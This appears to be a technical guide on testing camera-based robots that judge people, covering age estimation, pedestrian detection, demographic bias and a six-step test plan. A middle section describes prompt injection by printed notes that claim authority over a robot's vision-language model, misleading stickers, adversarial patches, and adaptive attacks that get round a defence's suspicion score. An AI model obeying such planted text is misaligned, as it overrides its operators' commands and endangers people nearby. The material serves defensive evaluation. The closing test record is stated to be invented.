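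A fake moustache failed in a demonstration by Roblox, a gaming platform that uses Persona's age estimation. According to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*, Roblox recruited children to try to fool the system in front of NBC News, and the system placed a boy with a fake moustache in the band from nine to 15. Biometric Update notes that the moustache was a bad one and not a real attempt at deception. The band is also so wide that the moustache could have added several years to the boy's estimated age without moving him out of it. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether a moustache can easily mislead the estimator.

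The same platform had done worse earlier in the year. Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* describes a child who drew wrinkles and stubble on his face and was classified as 21 or older, and another who was classified as an adult after using a photograph of the singer Kurt Cobain. Roblox replied that it was pleased with the rollout and that nobody should expect a flawless system overnight. The system may have improved between January and the demonstration, but one staged attempt that failed to fool it and one reported attempt that succeeded can't establish that.

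Surveys suggest that few children use disguises to get around age checks. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 for the British government, found that 24% of all children had got around an age check by pretending to be someone else. Of those who had pretended to be old enough, 6% had used altered images or a disguise, or between 1% and 2% of all children. Giving a false date of birth was far more common, at 45%. The answers are self-reported and concern online checks, where typing a false birthday is often enough. Customers at a robot bar can't type in a birthday, so disguises could make up a larger share of the attempts there.

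Children interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) also found easier ways to pass a face check than makeup. One girl mentioned red lipstick, but others described asking an older cousin to do the scan, and a 15-year-old boy described putting his phone in front of a YouTube video of someone else's face scan. The cousin's scan would be hard to block with any age estimator, because the estimated age is correct.

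### Adults who alter nothing

Engadget also reports that the Roblox age check mistook adults for minors, placing a 23-year-old at 16 or 17 and an 18-year-old between 13 and 15. Engadget does not say that either had altered their appearance. At a bar that used such a check, both would have to show ID to get a drink.

Roblox says that its age estimates are off by no more than 1.4 years on average for users under 18. The 23-year-old is not in that group, so the figure doesn't measure errors like theirs. The figure suits a platform concerned with children, but a bar also needs error rates for the adults it will turn away.

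Even an error rate for all adults can hide a group that the classifier misjudges unusually often. Suppose that a robot wrongly refuses 60% of adults with a facial difference, such as a burn scar, a cleft lip or a facial palsy, and 10% of other adults. If one adult customer in 500 has a facial difference, the overall rate is 10.1% instead of 10.0%. No operator would notice that increase, although the robot would refuse customers with a facial difference on most visits.

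In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial software for classifying people as male or female had the highest error rates for women with darker skin and much lower rates for men with lighter skin. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. Those products are now outdated, and the study covered only gender classification, not age, but its method of reporting errors separately for combinations of traits is still useful. Sarridis, Papadopoulos and two other researchers later found a similar pattern in software that compares two faces, with substantially higher error rates for some groups, such as Asian women.

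Face veils and medical masks hide the lower half of the face, so the detector may find no face at all, in which case the robot never estimates an age. If it does find one, the estimator has to work from the eyes and forehead and may rely more on features such as eye makeup, which could push the estimate up or down. The direction and size of the error depend on the product, so a supplier needs to measure both missed faces and age errors on people who actually wear veils or masks. Drawing a mask on stored photographs, as in the stubble experiment, would be an easy first test but would leave out how fabric folds and casts shadows.

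### People whom a detector misses

For a delivery robot, the error comparable to misjudging someone's age is failing to detect a person. Early evidence comes from research on cars. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors on four collections of street images and found that they missed children significantly more often than adults in 30 of the 32 combinations. On average, they missed men about as often as women, and people with light skin about as often as people with dark skin. But on one collection of night-time images, seven of the eight detectors missed women more often than men.

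The gap is probably partly due to children being shorter and filling less of the image. A pavement robot's camera is lower and closer to people than a car's, so the size of the gap may differ. But children also behave less predictably around a moving machine, and a supplier who tests only with adult volunteers would not find out whether the gap exists.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) reports that hiding any one joint significantly raised the rate at which detectors missed pedestrians. A luggage trolley in front of a hotel guest hides several joints at once. The detectors also missed people more often when they stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight, or appeared from the side. Someone waiting at a crossing is therefore harder to detect than someone striding across it.

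These results suggest that detectors may have trouble with wheelchair users, whose legs may be partly hidden by the chair and who sit lower than a standing adult. This is an inference from joints and posture, not a measured rate, and a detector trained on enough pictures of wheelchairs might work well. A buyer should ask for the rate for wheelchair users and how many people it is based on.

In the interviews for *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), nine participants with mobility disabilities questioned whether pavement robots could navigate around them, since mobility aids make people move differently. Several said they would feel reassured if the robot showed that it had recognised their disability. This is a reasonable wish, but to avoid a collision, the robot only has to detect that someone is there.

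*DROW* (2016) describes an early detector that found wheelchairs and walking frames with a laser scanner instead of a camera. The detector often confused walking frames with wheelchairs, probably because its training data contained many more wheelchairs, but it accurately located the ones it detected. A robot that mistakes a walking frame for a wheelchair will still stop in the right place, although it may misjudge how the person will move next. According to the paper, a camera-based detector would need far more training data because mobility aids look so different from one another.

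### Why innocent and deliberate changes look alike

An age estimator uses only the image, so it gives two people similar estimates if their images are similar in the features the network has learned to use.

Suppose a robot's age estimator would put a girl of 17 and a woman of 20 both at 22 without makeup. Both wear red lipstick, the girl to look older and the woman because she likes it, and the estimator now puts both at 26. With a threshold of 25, the robot serves both. If the supplier corrects the estimator so that lipstick no longer raises the estimate, the robot refuses both. No rule based only on the estimate and the lipstick can serve the woman and refuse the girl.

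Software that looks for tampering can also flag people who aren't trying to fool it. Roblox told the Daily Dot that its age check detects and flags manipulated appearances, including makeup. Many adults wear makeup every day, so a makeup flag isn't by itself evidence of cheating. Similarly, when software looks for drawn beards, a dark patch with a sharp edge on someone's jaw may be pencil, a tattoo or a birthmark.

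An identity document would separate the two cases. A record that the robot refused the same face without lipstick ten minutes earlier would be weaker evidence, because the woman might have put on lipstick for some other reason. The robot would also have to store or compare faces to detect the earlier refusal.

A delivery robot should slow down and stop when its detector has low confidence about a shape, whether that is because someone is wearing a patterned shirt designed to fool it or because someone is sitting in a wheelchair.

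## Robots that ask a vision-language model about a person

A robot maker can use a vision-language model instead of building an age estimator. This is a general model that takes an image and text and returns text. The robot sends it the camera image with a question such as "How old does this customer look?", and the control program treats a reply of "31" like any other estimate. Two of the seven models in the drawn-stubble experiment worked this way.

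### From a fixed list to free answers

An ordinary age estimator can return only what its maker built it to return. No image, however strange, will make it answer "criminal". CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, removed this limit. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. Like a face recogniser, CLIP turns an image $x$ into an embedding $F(x)$, but it also turns each label $\ell_k$ into an embedding $G(\ell_k)$. The user writes down any labels they like, and CLIP picks the one with the highest cosine:

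$$\hat{k}=\arg\max_k\;\cos\big(F(x),G(\ell_k)\big).$$

A robot can use CLIP to find a blue mug today and a corkscrew tomorrow without retraining the model. But CLIP always picks one of the labels it is given, even if none of them fits. If a program offers only "doctor" and "criminal", CLIP labels every customer as one or the other.

Newer vision-language models write their own answers. Asked about a customer's age, such a model might reply "31", "mid-twenties", or that it can't judge age from a photograph. A program with a threshold of 25 can't tell whether "mid-twenties" is above or below it. The maker can instruct the model to return only a number and have the robot ask for a document if it returns anything else. This makes the output predictable again, but the model still processes everything in the image, including writing. Anyone who can edit the question can also make the robot check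 something other than age without changing the model.

### Writing that changes the answer

In a typographic attack, someone puts written words in front of the camera to change how the model interprets the scene. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, trace these attacks to a 2021 study of CLIP. In that study, Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on objects and found that CLIP classified the objects according to the labels. Because CLIP places images and texts in the same space, a word in the picture competes with the object for the final score. Other models are also vulnerable. Iranmanesh and Liu cite the SCAM benchmark, in which such writing lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes later attacks on models that write their own answers.

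Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot that fetches objects, and placed stickers bearing the name of the wanted object around the rooms. When a sticker misled CLIP, the robot often picked up the wrong thing and delivered it. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 runs. They chose those 59 from 1,199 because the robot often failed without any attack, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often the attack would work in an ordinary home. The robot also stored each label in a map of the room, where it remained after the sticker was out of sight. Similarly, a robot bartender that stores "adult" in a guest's account after one misleading image would repeat the error all evening.

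None of these experiments tested whether writing on clothes changes an estimated age. If it does, the estimate could be too high or too low, even when the wearer isn't trying to deceive the robot. For example, a robot might underestimate the age of a 40-year-old man because his football shirt has a large 17 on it.

### Notes that give the robot instructions

Written text can also redirect the robot's task. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed the work table of a real robot arm, with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They gave each photograph to three models with a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, and asked what the arm should do. The arm never moved, and an attack counted as successful if the model chose the item and basket that the note's writer wanted.

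The researchers tested each combination of 20 attack notes, three table layouts and three versions of the command ten times, which gives 1,800 trials per model. But they had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the evidence is closer to 180 separate cases. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
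| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Notes that look like ordinary signs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Notes that claim authority, by command | 57–80% | 63–80% | 6–13% |
| All notes, model told to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| All notes, second query checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| All notes, software blanks out text first | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A harmless note never caused the error, so the error depended on the note's content. Gemini was more vulnerable when the command spelled out the sorting rule (41.2%) than when it only named the basket (21.3%). Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite. If so, a bar should ask the model only for an age, without mentioning the threshold, and make the comparison in ordinary code. A note could still change the model's age estimate but not the threshold.

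In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so an operator who keeps these explanations could search them for attacks afterwards. The explanations are less helpful for understanding why Qwen did better. Samarakoon and colleagues say that Qwen followed the note every time it mentioned one, which contradicts their report that it explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of failed attacks.

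Blanking out text worked perfectly here, although nobody tested it against notes designed to get past it. A robot bartender that reads identity documents can't blank out all text, but it can read the documents through a separate scanner and blank out text only in the image it uses to judge age.

Text can also mislead a moving robot. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested visible text against a small vehicle whose model chose between actions such as stopping, turning and moving forward. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time across the models tested. The tests varied the lighting, the viewing angle and the distance, which ranged from 1 to 5 metres, typical for a delivery robot on a pavement. The text had to be larger to work from further away.

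These rates don't carry over to other models, as the gap between Qwen and the other two shows. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI and Google have both released newer models than the ones Samarakoon and colleagues tested. The newer models may be better at ignoring notes, or they may read small print that the older ones missed. A supplier has to test the exact version the robot uses and test again after an update, which can happen on a remote server without any change to the robot.

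### Patterns that change a movement

Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes the camera image and an instruction and outputs the next movement rather than a written answer. An attacker can compute a perturbation for such a model with the gradient methods described earlier, but the goal is a wrong movement instead of a wrong label.

The clearest physical result comes from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), which tested a printed patch on a real robot arm running OpenVLA-7B, a freely available model. The patch was on a stand in view of the overhead camera. The arm attempted two handling tasks, each 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. Its success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other. The patch faced the camera, which favours the attacker, and the arm often failed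 even without the patch, but the success rate still fell by more than four fifths on both tasks.

A sphere partly avoids the problem of having to face the camera, because some of its surface is visible from any side. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that a sphere with a computed texture reduced average task success by 31.2% to 39.9% for two other models, in tests that included a real robot.

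An attacker can also choose which wrong movement a robot makes. In a demonstration for *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a robot arm was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the researchers held a printed patch in view. The arm moved to the position they had chosen and stayed there until they took the patch away, then resumed its task. They could repeat the effect. In the paper's simulated tests, the robot failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimised one, so it's quite possible that a customer's boldly patterned shirt would also disturb such a robot.

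*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier work for treating every malfunction as a safety problem, when a robot that stalls may hurt nobody. It counts only violations based on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people. These violations include bringing a dangerous tool too close to a person, moving too fast and touching a forbidden object. Altering the camera images caused violations in 52% of cases in the most severe category, 67% in the middle one and 50% in the mildest. The two models attacked were not general-purpose assistants, so the figures are again specific to those models.

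*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, points out that many systems use the same few image encoders, the parts that turn an image into features, and that a flaw in an encoder passes to every robot built on it. This is the iCub problem on a larger scale. A buyer comparing two products should ask whether they use the same encoder, because if they do, one may not catch the other's errors.

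### The "criminal" block

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested a robot on questions that it could not answer from what it saw. All the errors described so far were on questions with a right answer: the banana belongs in the blue basket, and the customer is 17.

"Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes" tested a published control method for robot arms that relied on CLIP. In each of 1.3 million simulated trials, two blocks lay on a table, each covered with a passport-style photograph of a different person. The people in the photographs had stated their own race and sex. The robot received one of 62 commands, such as to pack the "doctor block" or the "criminal block" in a brown box, and could make up to three moves.

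When the command used "criminal" instead of "person", the robot chose Black men's faces about 10% more often, after adjusting for how often it chose white men's. "Janitor" had a similar effect for Latino men. The robot chose women less often for "doctor", and Black and Latina women more often for "homemaker". Across all commands, it packed about 50% of the blocks showing men's faces and 40% of those showing women's.

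Hundt and colleagues count any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype. With 1.3 million trials, even a trivial difference can be significant, so the size of the gaps is more informative than their finding that 27 of 28 pairs of groups differed. The largest gap was almost 12 percentage points. They also report that the robot "successfully refused" in 33% of trials, though they point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would score 100%. The method had no way to recognise an improper command, so in those trials the robot presumably failed to pack anything.

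In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, similar questions without images. Each prompt described a robot's task and a person, for example "a blind person", and the researchers calculated how likely the model was to continue with each permitted answer, such as low, medium or high trust. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people. Mistral rated Palestinian and Muslim people as a high security risk, with a probability of at least 0.7. GPT-3.5 also predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" but not for a "Romani" person, although the two words can refer to the same people. A robot could therefore treat someone differently depending on which word its vision software used.

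The biases varied in direction. Both models tended to give low rescue priority to socially dominant groups, such as white and able-bodied people. The prompts stated the personal characteristic, so the study doesn't show how often a robot with a camera would mention it unprompted.

The models in both studies are now outdated. More recent audits have examined related questions but have not repeated the block experiment. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 frontier language models pairs of written emergency calls that differed only in a demographic detail. The priorities the models assigned showed bias when the seriousness of the call was unclear, but hardly any when it was clear. Gender bias was stronger in Mandarin and race bias was stronger in English, so a test in one language may miss a problem in another. If robots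 behave similarly, the customers most exposed to bias at a bar are those near the threshold for being served.

*LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines whether models that decide when a car should give way share human drivers' tendency to yield less often to some groups. The researchers could add a personal characteristic to a written scene without changing anything else. Street photographs that differ only in who is crossing are hard to find, so for images they had to compare different scenes that the model itself judged to be similar. Anyone who audits a delivery robot with street photographs will have the same difficulty.

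### Labels that a face does not reveal

Hundt and colleagues call a command physiognomic if it requires a judgement about a person that the image contains no data for. The table applies this idea to questions an operator might be tempted to ask.

| Question about a customer | What would settle it | What the face shows |
|---|---|---|
| Is she 18 or older? | Her date of birth | Useful but rough evidence |
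| Is he drunk? | A breath or blood test | Weak evidence, easily confused with illness or tiredness |
| Is she a doctor? | A professional register | Nothing |
| Does he have a criminal record? | Court records | Nothing |
| Will she cause trouble tonight? | Nothing available when she orders | Nothing |

Robustness means that small changes to the image don't change the output. This is useful for judging age, because if the robot correctly puts customer C below 18, robustness keeps it correct when he adds a sticker. A tester can check both accuracy and robustness against his date of birth. But a classifier that calls everybody a criminal is also perfectly robust, since no pattern changes its output, and it is useless.

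A classifier that sorted people as "trustworthy" by skin colour could also be very robust, since hats, glasses and stickers would barely affect it. That robustness would make it harder for people it wrongly distrusted to change the result. Equal error rates wouldn't justify using it either, because a robot that labelled faces from every group "criminal" equally often would still be accusing people without evidence.

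More testing cannot help either, because nothing in the photograph shows whether the robot's answer is correct. A tester could ask a hundred people which faces look trustworthy and measure how well the robot agrees with them, but this would measure how well it had learned their prejudices. The supplier should therefore leave such questions out of the robot. A buyer can confirm this for a fixed classifier by reading its list of outputs, but for a vision-language model the buyer needs to see every question the software can send and know who can change them.

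## Testing the robot before it decides about people

A tester can check a robot's estimates of age against dates of birth, but the result depends on the camera, the room and the customers as well as the software. The hotel bartender from earlier sections pours at an estimated age of 25 or more and asks everyone else for a document. Its buyer can test it in six steps:

1. Fix the decision, the threshold and the highest acceptable error rates.
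2. Measure ordinary errors on people who alter nothing.
3. Repeat with simple alterations, such as hats, makeup and poor light.
4. Repeat with computed patterns, without access to the model and then with it.
5. Test the whole robot in the place where it will work.
6. Start again after every change of model or camera.

The cheap tests come first because a robot that fails a test with eyebrow pencil doesn't need an expensive one with computed patterns. The later steps also use the results of step 2, since the flip rate counts only people the robot classified correctly before the alteration.

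### Limits and ordinary errors

The buyer should write down the error limits before testing starts, or they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the test produces. A limit can rule out most of the market. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* uses NIST's results of 6 November 2026 to consider a buyer who wants fewer than 1% false passes for both sexes, at the UK and US age thresholds for alcohol, on every type of photograph tested. Only one of 61 algorithms meets that limit, and five meet a limit of 1.5%.

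False refusals also need a limit. In the August 2025 tests by Hanaoka and colleagues, the best algorithm at a threshold of 25 passed only 1.9% of seventeen-year-olds, the lowest rate, but it sent 14% of adults to a further check. That 14% assumes equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 71, so the share would be far higher at a student bar, where more of the adults are under 25.

The ages of the underage test group matter just as much. One algorithm passed 2.0% of fourteen-year-olds and 10.3% of seventeen-year-olds. A test with equal numbers of each would give a rate of about 6%, but if nine out of ten minors who try the bar are 17, the rate there is about 9.5%. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore weight the false pass rate $\mathrm{FPR}_i$ at each age $i$ by that age's share of the population, $w_i$, and by how likely someone of that age is to try, $p_i$:

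$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i\,\mathrm{FPR}_i}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}.$$

Nobody knows $p_i$ for a robot bar, so the tester has to guess it and should say so in the report.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. Another algorithm passed 5.5% of seventeen-year-olds overall, but 20% of young women born in East Africa and none of the young men born in Eastern Europe. The tester should record false passes and false refusals separately for each group, and keep the estimated ages as well as the decisions. Biometric Update's *Beyond accuracy* points out that estimating a seventeen-year-old as 14 or as 20 gives the same three-year error, but only the estimate of 20 helps him get alcohol.

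### Simple alterations

Next, the same volunteers come back with hats, glasses, makeup, drawn stubble or a scarf. The tester should allow each person as many tries as a customer would get and record how many they needed.

Some people's age estimates will cross the threshold without any alteration to their appearance. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on 1,688 frames from a 60-second phone video of one man. The estimates varied considerably even while he kept nearly still, and more when he talked, smiled or frowned. A volunteer estimated at 24.5 may well be estimated at 25.2 a minute later. The tester should therefore ask everyone to repeat the visit unaltered, with the same number of tries. If 2% cross the threshold on the unaltered repeat and 9% cross it with drawn stubble, the stubble probably accounts for about seven percentage points.

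In this step, the tester should also try dim light, blur and a dirty lens. Age estimators tend to guess too high for young people and too low for old ones. Christopher Gaul of the face-recognition company Cognitec warned at a workshop that a worse image pushes the estimate further towards the average, according to Biometric Update's *Facial age estimation adoption puts pressure on ecosystem*. A minor could therefore raise the estimate by leaning out of the light or smearing the lens. The tester should check whether the robot pours, refuses or abstains, and record abstentions in a separate column because they are neither false passes nor correct refusals.

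### Computed patterns, with and without the model

In the black-box test, the tester imitates customer C. He trains a substitute model, computes adversarial patterns on it, prints them and takes them to the robot, observing only what a customer can see. In the white-box test, he computes the patterns on the robot's own estimator, using the gradient methods and the averaging over views described earlier.

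If a tester can fool the classifier in the black-box test, a customer could too. A failed attempt shows less about whether the classifier is robust, because the substitute model may have been poor. The white-box test gives a better idea of the worst case, and a competent tester's failure with full access is much stronger evidence of robustness than a black-box failure. A supplier who won't give the model to a buyer can still give it to an independent laboratory.

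Each computed pattern needs a control of the same size and brightness, such as a random pattern. If the control causes misclassifications as often as the computed pattern, the robot has trouble with anything stuck to a face, and its maker should treat this as an ordinary error.

### The robot in its place

A volunteer can pass every test on a laptop and still get a different result at the bar, partly because of the size of the face in the image. Yoti, which sells age estimation, reports about 150 pixels between a person's eyes in typical live checks, according to Biometric Update. Suppose the robot bartender's camera is 640 pixels wide and has a 60-degree lens. At one metre, its image covers a strip about 1.15 metres wide, so eyes 6.3 centimetres apart are 35 pixels apart. A supplier's results from phone selfies would be weak evidence of how this robot performs.

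The tester should try the distances, angles and lighting in which the robot will see customers, including evening light and seated customers. Two people should sometimes approach together, and the robot's arm should move as it does in service, since it may block the camera. An attempt succeeds if the robot fills the glass (with water, during the test), whatever age the estimator returned. Using this criterion means the test also covers the face detector, the control program and the document scanner.

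A test of a delivery robot should record whether it stops in time. A robot that drives at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared needs 1.5 metres to stop. If it normally detects a pedestrian three metres away, it can miss him for at most one second and still stop in time. The longest run of missed frames in the simulated tests of patterned clothing lasted longer than that. The tester should use a dummy in place of the pedestrian, vary the robot's speed and record the smallest gap between the robot and the dummy on each approach.

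### After every change

An update can reduce a classifier's average error while increasing its errors for the people whose classification matters most. Biometric Update reports that, in NIST's November results, an update from Shufti, an identity-checking company, reduced the average error for people aged 65 and over from 10.3 to 5.9 years but raised it for children from 2.9 to 11.9 years. At the two alcohol thresholds, its false pass rates on airport photographs fell by more than half for men, to about 3%, but rose for women, to 13.8% and 10.4%. A bar that installed the update because of its results for men would therefore have served alcohol to more girls.

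If the volunteers agree, the tester can keep the images from the first test and run them through each new version of the model on the day it arrives. This takes little work and can reveal a large change, but the tester also has to compute new patterns, because the old ones were designed for the old model. The stored images are no use after a change of camera, because they were taken with the old one. New lamps or a higher counter also call for at least a short test with live volunteers.

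### One person, one result

A camera that takes 25 images a second gives a tester 1,000 results from one volunteer in 40 seconds, but they mostly show how the software handles that volunteer. Hanaoka and colleagues also used 1,991 photographs of the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself daily since 2000. All six algorithms in their first round overestimated his age in nearly every picture, by around five years. A tester with only these pictures might conclude that the software overestimates everyone's age by five years.

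The unit of counting is the person. Before the test, the tester decides what counts as a success, such as a pour within three tries, and each person then contributes one success or one failure. Separate rates for each distance, angle and lighting condition are useful, but the denominator of each is still the number of people. Testing 20 people in eight conditions gives 20 results per condition, and the sample is still 20 people, not 160.

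A test in which sixty people wear the same printed pattern shows how that pattern works on different people, but very little about how other patterns would work.

### What sixty failures prove

Suppose that 60 volunteers each try to get past the robot and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one at which 60 failures in a row would happen one time in twenty:

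$$(1-p)^{60}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%.$$

The observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be as high as about 4.9%. At that rate, if ten such attackers came to the bar, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would get a drink. One success among the 60 would raise the upper limit to 7.7%.

To bring the limit below 1%, the tester needs 299 people and no successes. For 0.1% he needs about 3,000, more than most buyers can recruit. (A handy approximation is three divided by the number of people.)

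The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. If the 60 trials came from 12 people with five tries each, and each person got the same result every time, there are only 12 independent trials and the limit is 22%. Splitting the volunteers into groups also leaves fewer trials for each estimate. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 people with no successes, so showing it for each of 12 groups takes 708. A buyer can instead use large collections of photographs to compare groups, and use live volunteers to check whether the robot at the bar does roughly as well as the software did on those photographs.

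### Why old attacks make a robot look safe

Suppose a supplier shows the robot 40 published adversarial patterns and none of them gets a false pass. The patterns' inventors computed them for other models, so most would probably have failed against this robot even without its defence. The supplier can check by repeating the test with the defence switched off. If only two of the 40 patterns get a false pass this time, the defence stopped only those two, and the original result is very little evidence that the robot is secure.

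A supplier can also train the robot on the 40 test patterns and then pass the test easily, but an attacker who knows this will compute a pattern outside that set.

An adaptive tester designs the attack around the defence. Suppose that the robot has software that gives each image a suspicion score $h$ and refuses if the score is too high. The tester adds this score to the calculation used for the turtle:

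$$\max_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[g(t(x'))-\mu\,h(t(x'))\big].$$

Here $g$ is still the estimated age, $t$ is one combination of angle, distance and light, and $\mu$ sets how much weight the tester gives to staying unnoticed. He tries different values of $\mu$ until he finds a pattern that raises the estimated age enough without triggering the refusal, or until he runs out of time. If the defence blurs the image first, he includes the blur in the calculation. If it takes a majority vote over several frames, he looks for a pattern that succeeds in most of them.

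He also has to check that his attack works. It should succeed easily with the defence off. Its success rate should rise when he allows a larger change to the image, and with no limit on the change it should nearly always succeed, because he could then replace C's face with that of a man of fifty. If the attack fails any of these checks, something is wrong with it, and its failure to fool the robot isn't evidence that the defence works. Defences have passed weaker tests and then failed against adaptive attacks, as the next section describes.

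Even an adaptive test that finds no successful attack shows only that one tester failed in the time available. The tester should therefore record how many days they spent, what they knew about the model and which defences they tried to get around.

### Testing without minors

Minors are the most important group in the test and the hardest to recruit. A tester needs their consent and usually their parents' consent, and would be asking children to practise buying alcohol from a machine. Some children decline even when the test doesn't involve alcohol. In Australia's 2025 trial of age checks, a number of pupils opted out of the school tests, although many of them joined after watching their classmates, according to Biometric Update's report of a workshop.

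At a threshold of 25, volunteers aged 18 are a reasonable substitute for seventeen-year-olds. In the tables by Hanaoka and colleagues, every algorithm passed eighteen-year-olds more often than seventeen-year-olds, and the best one passed 3.0% and 1.9% of them respectively. The tester can count every drink the robot pours for an eighteen-year-old without a document as a false pass, which should slightly overstate the rate for seventeen-year-olds. Eighteen-year-olds would be a bad test of a robot that has to recognise twelve-year-olds, and they can't be used at a threshold of 18 because the robot is supposed to serve them.

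Stored photographs of minors are another option. The data company Unidata sells a collection of more than 26,000 images of over 2,500 people aged 7 to 21, according to Biometric Update's *New facial age estimation training datasets from Unidata capture kids, teens aging*. But if the supplier trained the estimator on the same collection, the test will overstate its accuracy. Artificially generated faces avoid the consent problem but don't capture how real faces change with age.

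Software can add beards and makeup to such photographs, but it doesn't reproduce how pencil shines under a lamp or how a scarf moves. A simulation can therefore overstate or understate the real effect. In the drawn-stubble experiment, a more realistic beard changed more decisions than the crude one. To check how accurate a simulation is, the tester can put real makeup on 20 adults, simulate the same makeup on photographs of them, and compare how many years each adds to their estimated ages.

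### What existing evaluations cover

A buyer can use NIST's figures for ordinary errors, which are far better than any a bar could collect because they come from around eleven million photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues say that the evaluation is not a certification or a test of a full age check, and that the algorithms are prototypes and may not be available as finished products. The evaluation also leaves out sessions in which a person can try again in front of the camera, as every customer at a bar can. According to NIST, developers can submit a new version at most once every four months, so the version in the robot may have no published result.

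ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing how well a biometric system detects presentation attacks. For each kind of attack, the tester reports the share of attempts that the detector accepts as genuine. The tester also reports how often the detector rejects honest users. Reporting each kind of attack separately is a good rule for robots too, since an attacker will choose the kind that works. The standard sets no pass mark. It covers biometric systems in general, and a good result may mean only that the system detects photographs and masks. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium, a biometrics laboratory, pointed out at a workshop that someone who wears makeup to look older is attacking the system with a live face, so a liveness check won't stop him.

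ISO/IEC 27566 covers age assurance, which means finding out whether someone is old enough. Biometric Update's *First international standard on age assurance sees publication* describes part 1, from 2025, as a framework that sets out the core characteristics of such systems, including privacy and security. Parts 2 and 3 were committee drafts in March 2026. In September, *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis* (McConvey, 2026) reported that part 3, on analysing and comparing systems, had reached public draft. Biometric Update's *Age assurance standard builds out with new draft on analysis* says this part covers test methods, sampling, demographics and reporting, which would make it the most useful part for a tester. Part 2, on technical approaches, was still in preparation in October, when *Part 4 of global age assurance standard to cover interoperability* (McConvey,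 2026) reported plans for a fourth part.

Companies can already get certificates for part 1. ITL has one for its MyCheckr units, and the assessment covered functionality, performance, privacy, security and acceptability, according to Biometric Update's *ITL’s biometric age assurance offerings obtain ISO/IEC certification*, which relies on a company release. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Certification Scheme for Age Assurance Systems and Components* (2025) allows certificates for whole systems or single components, such as a liveness check or a document scanner. A certificate for a component built into a robot doesn't cover what the robot's arm does with the component's output.

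| Evaluation | What it covers | What it leaves untested on a moving robot |
|---|---|---|
| NIST age estimation | Age estimates from stored images of people, by age, sex and region of birth | The robot's own camera, disguises, repeated tries, two faces at once, blur from movement |
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Detection of presentation attacks, by kind of attack | Years gained by a live face with makeup, errors as distance and angle change, the robot's response |
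| ISO/IEC 27566-1 | A framework for age assurance systems | Error rates in this place, the arm's movements, detection of pedestrians |

None of the three tests whether a delivery robot stops for someone in a patterned shirt.

### A test record for the robot bartender

The results below are invented. Volunteers aged 18 stand in for minors, so a pour without a document counts as a false pass.

| Item | Entry |
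|---|---|
| Versions and date | Estimator 4.2, control program 1.9, original camera, 12 November 2026 |
| Decision | Pours at an estimate of 25 or more, otherwise asks for a document |
| Limits set beforehand | Upper limit of 5% for false passes in every test, 10% for false refusals |
| Place | Hotel lobby, by day and in the evening |
| Positions | 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera and turned 30 degrees |
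| Tries | One in the ordinary tests, up to three per person in the others |
| Tester's effort | Ten days, with full access to the model for the last five |
| Test again after | Any new estimator, control program, camera or lighting |

| Test | People | Errors | Rate | Upper limit (95%) | Where the errors were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passes, nothing altered | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5 among women in evening light |
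| False refusals, ages 30 to 70 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 7.1% | 3 among 9 wheelchair users |
| Abstentions, no face found | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3 among 8 people with face veils |
| Flips, unaltered repeat | 98 | 2 | 2.0% | 6.3% | Both had estimates above 24 before |
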